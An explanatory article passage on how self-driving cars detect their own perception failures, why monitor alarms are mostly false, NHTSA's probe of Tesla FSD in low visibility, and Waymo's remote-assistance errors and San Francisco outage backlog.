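Missed detections leave a bigger gap in the public record, because a car does not brake for something it fails to detect. The Tempe car slowed by less than 3 metres per second in the six seconds before it hit the woman, so its braking would not have met the threshold. A missed detection enters the record only if it leads to a crash, a reportable takeover or a complaint.

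Police officers can now supply some of the missing cases. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the California DMV within 72 hours. The department can then ask for camera footage that shows what the system was tracking. This could help find cases of misread traffic lights and school-bus signals, which often lead to a visible violation without a crash or hard braking, but only if an officer is there to see it.

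## How a car detects that it cannot see and warns its driver

A car that misses a pedestrian drives on as if the road were clear, and its list of objects doesn't show the error. To detect such failures as they happen, engineers add a monitor, a separate program that estimates whether perception is working, which researchers also call introspection. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman explain in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that an alarm from the monitor can hand control to a person at Level 3 or trigger a safe stop at Level 4. At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road, so the alarm warns them that the system has become less reliable.

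A monitor can use the raw sensor data, the detector's internal calculations or its final output. The choice determines which failures it can detect.

### Scores, second models and familiar images

The monitor that needs the least computation uses the detector's own confidence scores. It raises an alarm when they drop, as when fog turns "car, 0.95" into "car, 0.55" (invented figures). This works only if low scores go with errors, and poor calibration weakens that link. The method also fails for the most dangerous errors. A pedestrian whom the detector misses may have no box and therefore no score, and a school bus labelled "truck, 0.97" scores higher than most correct detections.

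A monitor can also run several models on the same image and compare the objects they detect. If one model reports a pedestrian and the others don't, the monitor raises an alarm. A version that needs fewer resources runs one model several times with small random changes and measures how much its answers vary. Both versions can catch errors that vary between models or runs, but they miss errors that occur in all of them. In Vassilev and colleagues' road test, for example, all five detectors missed the same partly hidden stop sign, so comparing them would have raised no alarm.

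A monitor can also measure how far a new image is from the training data. Engineers first run the detector on its training images and store a numerical summary of its internal activity for each one. On the road, the monitor computes the same summary for each new image and finds the closest stored examples. If even those are far away, it raises an alarm. This method suits unfamiliar sights such as frozen roads and strange vehicles, but it can overlook failures in familiar scenes. For example, detectors still miss pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, although training data contain plenty of them. The monitor can also raise an alarm over something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a bus with a new paint scheme on an ordinary street.

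Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured this weakness on everyday photographs, not driving scenes. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photos. They then used several monitors, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, to reject photos in which the detector had probably missed someone. Three of the monitors measured how unusual the detector's internal data were, and these hardly helped. In the photos they accepted, the detector had found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people. The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos, so little about them was unusual, even when the detector had missed someone.

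The researchers' own monitor raised that figure to 84.5%. It compares the detector's internal data with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. They trained it on photos in which the detector had missed people and photos in which it had not. Its advantage was much smaller on photos with rain, snow or fog, where it reached 71.4% and the other three reached 67.3% to 68.3%. Knowing which images the detector fails on seems more useful than knowing which images are unusual, but that knowledge also becomes less reliable when conditions change.

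### Other sensors, earlier frames and image quality

Comparing sensors can reveal an object that one of them has missed. If lidar returns a solid cluster of points 30 metres ahead and the camera detector reports an empty lane, one of them must be wrong. The software has to align the two in time and position, or small timing errors will cause constant false alarms. It also has to allow for what each sensor can normally detect, since a distant pedestrian may return only a few laser points.

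Yatbaz and colleagues point out in their review that this method assumes enough of the sources are right for the wrong one to stand out. If strong light blinds the camera and saturates the lidar, both may wrongly indicate that the road is empty. A car with only cameras can compare one camera with another, but glare or fog may affect all of them.

The monitor can check for consistency over time without an extra sensor. It compares each list of objects with the previous ones and flags changes that are physically impossible or very unlikely, such as a vehicle turning into a bicycle. In Tempe, a simple consistency check could have flagged the woman's changing label before the crash. But the check misses errors that stay the same from frame to frame, such as a pedestrian who is never detected or who always gets the same wrong label.

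Image-quality checks examine the picture before the detector processes it. They may measure brightness, contrast, sharpness or the share of pixels that are completely white. Engineers can also train a network on images people have labelled as foggy, dirty or affected by glare. Unlike comparisons of detected objects, these checks can warn of trouble before any object is in view. They can't detect an error in a good image, such as when Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed a stop sign partly hidden by an ambulance in clear weather. They can also raise needless alarms, because a blurred image of an empty road may be harmless.

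### How monitors perform in tests

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) compared several monitors on a lidar detector, using the nuScenes recordings. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a strip 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. A wrong label or a position error of more than 3 metres also counted as a miss. By this standard, the detector failed in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

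One monitor summarises an object detector's internal activity in each frame with statistics such as averages and maximums. A small network trained on examples of failures then processes the statistics from four frames covering 1.5 seconds.

The table gives two measures. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed frame a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the false alarms that come with catching nearly every failure.

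| What the monitor uses | AUROC | Good frames flagged when it catches 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.44 | 95.7% |
| The same score averaged over four frames | 0.42 | 95.9% |
| Distance from the training data | 0.62 | 87.4% |
| Internal activity in one frame | 0.69 | 81.8% |
| Internal activity over four frames | 0.70 | 75.9% |

The confidence scores did worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss and also more chances of one very high score. The best monitor beat chance, but only slightly at the setting that catches 95% of failures, where about 18% of the frames it flagged would be failures, compared with 15% of all frames. Set to catch only half of the failures, it would still flag 24% of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as one source of evidence among several, not as a standalone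 alarm.

The monitor predicted failures half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. The researchers note that lasting errors may explain part of this result. If a detector is missing a cyclist now, it will probably still be missing the cyclist half a second later, so the monitor may give less early warning than the result suggests.

Results for camera detectors look better. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a monitor on internal data from four stages of a detector and compared it with one trained only on confidence scores.

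| Detector and dataset | AUROC, scores only | AUROC, internal data | Failed frames missed using internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.91 | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.84 | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3% |

Confidence scores were much more useful here than in the lidar test, probably in part because Keser and Knoll trained a model to interpret the scores, while Yatbaz and colleagues used only the highest one. The internal data helped most on KITTI and added very little on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset.

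The 3% miss rate in the last row needs caution, because a monitor can miss few failures by raising alarms most of the time. This monitor's published scores imply that about 31% of its alarms were false. That share may be higher in real driving, because it depends on how common failures are.

### Why nearly every alarm can be false

In both tests, a frame counted as a failure if even one object was missed, whether or not the miss was dangerous. Failures that endanger someone are much rarer, so an alarm is less likely to indicate a dangerous failure than a failure of any kind.

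Take an invented monitor that is far better than any of those above. It catches 95% of dangerous failures and raises a false alarm in only 1% of good scenes. One scene in 10,000 is a dangerous failure. In a million scenes there are 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 95. It also raises false alarms in 1% of the other 999,900 scenes, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

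Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If each scene lasts ten seconds, someone who drives an hour a day would get three or four false alarms a day and meet one real failure about every four weeks, after roughly 100 false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues call the likely result "alarm fatigue", in which people stop responding to warnings.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but catches fewer failures. The figures below are also invented.

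| Setting | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms per million scenes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Strict | 50 | 100 | 33% |

With the strict setting, an alarm deserves attention, but the monitor misses half of the failures. A driver who has learned to trust it may then assume that all is well when there is no alarm. For the monitor to catch 95% of failures and be right in half of its alarms, it could raise a false alarm in only about one in 10,500 good scenes.

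The calculation is less discouraging if the monitor takes the conditions into account. Suppose one scene in 100 in thick fog is a dangerous failure and the monitor's error rates are unchanged. About 49% of its alarms in fog would then be real. An image-quality check could therefore be used to determine when to act on the other monitors' alarms. However, the error rates would probably change in fog, where monitors have had less training data too.

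Engineers can also use different thresholds for different responses. Weak evidence may justify slowing from 70 to 60 miles per hour, because slowing unnecessarily does little harm. A loud alarm needs stronger evidence, because false alarms make drivers trust the system less. Emergency braking needs stronger evidence still, because a car behind may hit the braking car. Uber's system in Tempe handled uncertain evidence crudely, by applying the same one-second delay to every alarm.

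### How much time a driver needs

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 metres every second, or 156 metres in five seconds. For a warning to be useful, there must be enough time for the system to detect the poor visibility and alert the driver, for the driver to look up, understand the scene and act, and for the brakes to slow the car.

The table shows how the delay affects stopping. It assumes that the alert sounds when a stationary obstacle first becomes visible, and that the brakes then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber used. The delays are illustrative.

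| Time from alert to braking | Distance covered before braking at 70 mph | Total stopping distance at 70 mph | Highest speed that allows a stop within 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 101 m | 69 mph |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 133 m | 58 mph |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | 226 m | 36 mph |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 383 m | 21 mph |

If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a driver travelling at 70 miles per hour who takes five seconds to respond to an alert can't avoid a stopped vehicle, however good the detector is. The car therefore has to alert the driver because of the fog, before there is an obstacle to detect, and it should slow down without waiting for the driver.

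Recorded takeovers give some idea of realistic delays. In Tempe, the operator braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. She had just seen a person directly ahead and responded fast, but still too late. The 1.7 seconds does not include the time a warning would have needed to make her look up.

In Wang and Zhou's study of everyday Level 2 driving, drivers who braked for a vehicle ahead needed about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off to stop the situation getting worse. Many drivers had started to act before the switch-off and must have been watching the road, so designers should not assume that a driver looking at a phone would respond as quickly. A system that depends on a warning has to work for slower drivers too, and the average response time does not show how long they take.

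### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a "degradation detection system". This monitor is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. Since 17 October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether it does so.

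NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after companies' mandatory crash reports showed four crashes in reduced visibility. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024) shows that the agency sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November and two weeks later gave the company more time to answer some of them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, by the time it closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026.

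In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the system failed to recognise the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

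The monitor therefore failed when it was needed, at the same time as the detector. A shared cause is plausible because both depended on the same cameras. Radar could have independently checked for a vehicle ahead, but these findings do not establish that it would have prevented any particular crash.

The crash that killed a pedestrian happened on 28 November 2023, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla later judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean it would have prevented those three, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

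On the day the first phase ended, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million. Jalopnik describes this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. In the opening document, NHTSA said it was concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's monitor. It planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. It also said limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

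These concerns are not a finding that the cars are defective. The evidence shows that the monitor can fail when the detector fails, which is by itself a serious weakness in a warning system. But the evidence comes from crashes, where the monitor was most likely to have failed. It doesn't show how often the monitor recognised fog or glare and the driver took over safely, or how often people crash in the same conditions without FSD.

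### A yellow alert without a chime

NHTSA next asked Tesla for the information the agency would need to judge the monitor properly. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, it asked for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed failures and correct silences, along with the threshold and the size of the training set. With those four counts, the agency could do the calculation in the invented example with real figures. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage.

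In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency has asked why, and has requested any tests of how the change affected drivers. A company with too many false alarms might reasonably make them less intrusive, but a driver who is looking away from the screen needs the warning most and can easily miss a silent message.

In the letter, the agency also asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more real hazards after each one. It has also asked Tesla to explain an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Without the document's contents, the title is not evidence that Tesla thought removing radar was unsafe.

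### Tesla's defence

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, Newsday reported while covering a separate FSD investigation. This argument has some force in low visibility, because FSD is a Level 2 system and a driver who is watching the road can see fog as well as any camera can.

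But a driver who sees fog cannot tell from it how well the cameras are working. If the car keeps its speed and stays in its lane, the driver may assume that it can still detect the traffic ahead. Similarly, Seegert and colleagues' safety drivers sometimes could not tell whether their van had detected an object. Glare makes the problem worse, because sunlight that blinds a camera may be only uncomfortable for a driver wearing sunglasses. According to the July letter, the nine drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

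Tesla's publicity also weakens its defence, because the company relies on drivers to supervise in fog while telling them that fog is not a problem. In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Elsewhere in the investigation file, NHTSA objected to a Tesla function that could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

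Tesla said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance from glare. The agency has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. If the term means that the software uses the camera's raw light measurements, the technique could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not restore light that never reaches the camera, so it is less likely to help in thick dust or fog.

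### The investigation since July 2026

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them, and the agency agreed the next day to extend their deadline to 23 September, according to the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight included questions on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the attempts to reduce false alarms. The answer about the missing chime was still due on 12 August.

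Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) describes the engineering analysis as still under way. The article reports a crash on 13 October in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played any part.

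A warning also depends on the driver being awake and paying attention, which Tesla checks mainly with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing to early users in November 2026, is supposed to work more often with hats and sunglasses. But Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that also mention "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles". If that lets drivers look away for longer when the car is going faster, it reduces their attention when the car travels farther during each second of delay.

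## What happens when the car asks a remote operator

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so when its software can't interpret a scene confidently, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Their replies are the most detailed public account of it, but all seven refused to disclose how often their agents intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

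### How a request works

A request starts in the vehicle, when the software encounters a situation that calls for human judgement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of one of Aurora's driverless trucks reaching an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars also send requests when the software could confidently proceed but might benefit from more context, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. In either case, the software must have registered some doubt, so a car that has missed a pedestrian altogether will not send a request about that pedestrian.

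Waymo's agents wait in a pool rather than watching over particular cars, and the system passes each request to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent usually receives a view of the scene with a question or a proposed plan. Motional's agents can use the car's outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Zoox's tool also shows what the car intends to do. This helps agents spot a bad plan, but it could also influence their judgement, as suggested labels influenced some annotators in Penquitt and colleagues' study.

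A remote operator may give the car a fact, such as whether a road is closed, or may approve a plan or suggest a new path. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle is not normally permitted to make, and Motional's can suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

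The car's software carries out the suggestion and can delay or reject it. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. As a last resort, Tesla's agents can take over a stopped or barely moving car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving rather than remote assistance. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

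While a Waymo car waits for an answer, its software keeps driving and reassessing the scene. The company says the software resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent replies, presumably because the scene changes, for example when a van blocking the lane drives away. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it is meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If the connection fails, Waymo's cars are meant to look for a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's are meant to stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. Motional can also send staff to the car.

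These descriptions do not fully explain where a waiting car stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he does not know what Waymo's system does while it waits. He considers it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

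### Who answers, and how quickly

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialised team that deals with collisions and the police works only in the United States.

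These staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often agents help. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If an agent could answer two requests a minute without a break (an invented rate), the cars could receive at most one answer about every 3 miles. The true rate is probably far lower.

The table shows how long a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. It combines figures from the companies' letters with those they later gave Markey's office. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

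| Company | Where its agents work | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | Arizona and Michigan | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo | The Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms to the car | – |
| Zoox | United States | – | 333 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | – | – |
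| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | – | – |

Markey's office argues that such delays could make an agent's guidance dangerously out of date. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Delay is less of a concern for assistance than for remote driving, because the car handles sudden hazards itself and is often stopped when it requests help. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the extra tenth of a second for an agent in the Philippines adds little.

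The office's objection to Waymo's licensing policy is stronger. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one, and someone who has never driven in the United States may be slower to recognise an unusual American sign or signal. Waymo says it teaches them local US road rules and retrains all agents every six months. It measures agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage them to rush.

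### The wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented case of a remote agent giving a bad answer involved an agent in Michigan and a Waymo car in Austin. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. The Waymo car approached from the other direction in the left-hand eastbound lane and was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

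The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed the bus while the car waited for an answer. The agent replied "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it did the same, bringing the total to six vehicles.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, because a car can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can show that the path is blocked. But if the car asks an agent because its software cannot tell whether a bus's signals are active, the software has much less evidence with which to reject a wrong answer.

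It may still have some. Suppose the software gives a 70% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time (both figures are invented). The odds that the signals are active start at 7 to 3. An agent is 49 times as likely to answer "No" when the signals are off (98%) as when they are active (2%), so the updated odds are:

(7/3) × (1/49) = 1/21

That is a probability of about 4.5%. If passing an active school bus does 100 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1%, so one "No" is not enough to justify passing. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the probability to about 0.1%, but only if the two agents' errors are independent. If both receive the same blurred picture, they may well make the same mistake.

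The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have had a poor view, or have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Testing these possibilities would require the images the agent received.

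A slow connection seems unlikely to be the main cause, though Markey's office asks whether one gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's median delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the signals were presumably on when the car stopped for them and certainly on when it left.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency has since added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed another stopped Austin school bus. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that when the investigation opened in January, the NTSB expected it to take 12 to 14 months. A separate federal query concerns the software recall Waymo issued before the January incident.

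### The San Francisco power cut

The remote operator's answer in Austin was wrong, but answers can also come too late, as many did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but many stopped at junctions with hazard lights flashing and stayed there.

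Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline of the evening. At 4 pm, Waymo said it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 pm. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana wrote that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear.

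Experts at first suspected that the power cut had also disrupted the mobile network and cut the cars off from their remote staff. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* instead attributed the delays to a backlog of requests to those staff. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut but sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that replies were delayed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

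The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but not how long they took. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March 2026 hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is more than one for every five successful crossings. The two counts may overlap, because a car could wait for several minutes and then cross, and some cars may have stopped elsewhere.

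The surge also delayed calls from the emergency services, which were trying to report blocked roads. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars, and he said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. The hotline delays and the 4 pm statement support his view. But Waymo needed to fix the software too, because the rule that made the cars ask was part of it and helped create the surge that the staff could not handle.

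Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and revising the confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

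Waymo has given so few numbers that it is hard to judge whether its changes are sufficient. At a state regulator's conference in January, its representative largely repeated the backlog explanation and said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). To test the backlog explanation, an investigator would need the number of requests per minute, the number of agents on duty and the time each car waited.

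### How a backlog grows

An invented example shows how those three numbers fit together. Ten agents each answer two requests a minute, so together they answer 20. A power cut then causes cars to send 60 requests a minute. The queue grows by 40 cars a minute, and after five minutes it contains:

(60 − 20) × 5 = 200 cars

At 20 answers a minute, the last of those cars will wait another ten minutes, even if no other car joins the queue. The table shows how the result changes with the number of agents, the number of requests and the time each answer takes.

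| Situation | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after five minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30 | 60 | 13.3 | 233 | 17.5 minutes |

Doubling the staff shortens the last car's wait as much as halving the requests does, but halving the requests also halves the number of cars standing in the road. Agents under pressure might hurry because, as the bottom row shows, an extra 15 seconds looking at each scene would make the last car wait more than seven minutes longer.

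Ten agents would be enough on an ordinary day. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a question about once an hour, independently of one another. That makes about 17 requests a minute, and the number would exceed 30 by chance in only about one minute in a thousand. In a power cut, many cars ask at the same time because they meet the same failed traffic lights and run the same software, with the same rule about when to ask. If each car now asks once every 17 minutes, the total reaches about 60 requests a minute, which a staffing plan based on average demand would not allow for.

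Cars waiting in the queue can also cause new requests. Smith points out that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, and that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing. In the invented example, suppose each waiting car blocks the road and causes one more request every ten minutes. The 200 waiting cars would then cause 20 new requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer, so the queue would stay at 200 even after the traffic lights came back on.

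Answering requests in the order they arrive can make this worse, because the car blocking ten others may be near the end of the queue. Smith suggests that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. The company could also remove requests that cars have already resolved, so agents don't spend time on them.

Pausing the service reduces the number of new requests, but it has to happen early. In the invented example, the queue reached 200 cars in five minutes, so a manager who waits for complaints from the city will act too late. A company could instead stop accepting new trips automatically when the average wait passes a limit such as one minute. Cars already on the road would still need somewhere to park, and if they all tried to pull over on the same congested street, they could cause another jam.

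Many cars stopping at once is still a problem. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Should cars ask less often?

When cars send fewer requests, queues are shorter, but the software makes more decisions without a human check. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fleet makes 8,000 crossings at dark traffic signals during a power cut. Suppose the software alone would make a dangerous decision at 1 in 1,000 of them, and agents catch 80% of the errors they are asked about. Suppose also that the software can identify the 10% of crossings where it is least certain, and that these contain 70% of its errors.

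| Rule | Requests | Dangerous decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 8 |
| Ask at the least certain 10% | 800 | About 3.5 |
| Always ask | 8,000 | 1.6 |

If cars ask only at the 10% of crossings where they are least certain, they avoid more than half of the dangerous decisions. The remaining 3.5 are still about twice as many as if the cars always asked. But the table overstates the benefit of always asking because it leaves out the harm done by a long queue, such as a fire engine stuck behind a waiting car.

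The middle rule also depends on how well the software's uncertainty predicts its errors. If the least certain 10% of crossings contained only 10% of the errors, asking about them would reduce the dangerous decisions from 8 to 7.4. When Yatbaz and colleagues tested monitors, the highest confidence score in a frame predicted failures no better than chance. Before a company reduces the number of requests, it should therefore measure how many errors its cars make without asking.

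Waymo's plan to send its cars information about power cuts is better than just having them request help less often, because it gives the software new evidence. Normally, a traffic light that appears unlit could be broken, hidden by glare or showing a red light that the detector has missed. If the car has data showing that the district has no power, the signal is much more likely to be dead, and the car has good reason to treat the junction as a four-way stop without contacting an operator. The data has to be accurate street by street, because if one junction still has power, a car that wrongly treats its signal as dead could drive through a red light.

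School buses are a harder case because a message about the district can't show whether a particular bus has its stop arms out. A car that can't determine this could stay stopped while it asks an agent, then ask a second agent if the first answer conflicts with strong evidence from its own sensors. A second answer is easy to get on an ordinary morning, when agents are free. During a citywide surge, each second check would double the requests for that bus, so the company would need to reserve some agents for questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

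## How one error spreads through shared data, software and computers

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco at the same time partly because they all followed the same rule about when to request help. They also share training data, a map and driving software, and a new release reaches most of the fleet within weeks. A mistake in the data, map or software can therefore appear in thousands of cars.

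### From a recording to a release

A company turns its fleet's recordings into new driving software in roughly six steps, and an error can enter at each one.

| Step | How an error enters | What could stop it | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping recordings | Cars save only the moments that their software flags, and the software doesn't flag objects it missed | Also saving a random sample of ordinary driving | Outsiders report events that the company's own files lack |
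| Labelling | An automatic labeller gets one kind of object wrong every time | People relabel a sample without seeing the existing labels | The model agrees with its labels but not with the fresh ones |
| Training | The model copies a teacher model's mistakes, or new data improve one class and weaken another | Comparing the old and new models class by class | Recall falls for a few classes while the average rises |
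| Testing | The tests leave out a situation or measure the wrong thing about it | Adding a test for every past failure | A release passes its tests and then fails on the road |
| Sending out the release | Every car gets the fault before anyone notices it | Sending the release to a few cars first | Incidents rise soon after a release |
| Fitting the other stages to the model | Prediction and planning depend on habits of the old model | Retesting the whole system after any change | Each part scores better, but the car drives worse |

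The choice of recordings matters because a fleet records far more than people can label. Suppose a fleet encounters an unusual type of trailer 1,000 times (invented figures). The detector reports it with high confidence 700 times, reports it with low confidence 200 times and misses it 100 times. If the cars save only the low-confidence cases, the engineers get 200 recordings but none of the misses. The next model may then report the trailers it detects with more confidence but still miss the others. A random 1% sample of all driving would contain only about one of the misses. A better way to find them would be to save any moment when the lidar picks up a solid shape where the detector reports no object.

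A drop in the total number of test failures can hide new ones. In another invented example, the old release fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes. The new release fixes 60 of those failures but fails 40 scenes that the old one passed, so it has 80 failures and looks 20% better. The 40 new failures are software regressions, which are faults in behaviour that used to work. If they all involve stopped buses, the new release may be worse at handling stopped buses than the old one. Engineers therefore need to compare the two releases scene by scene.

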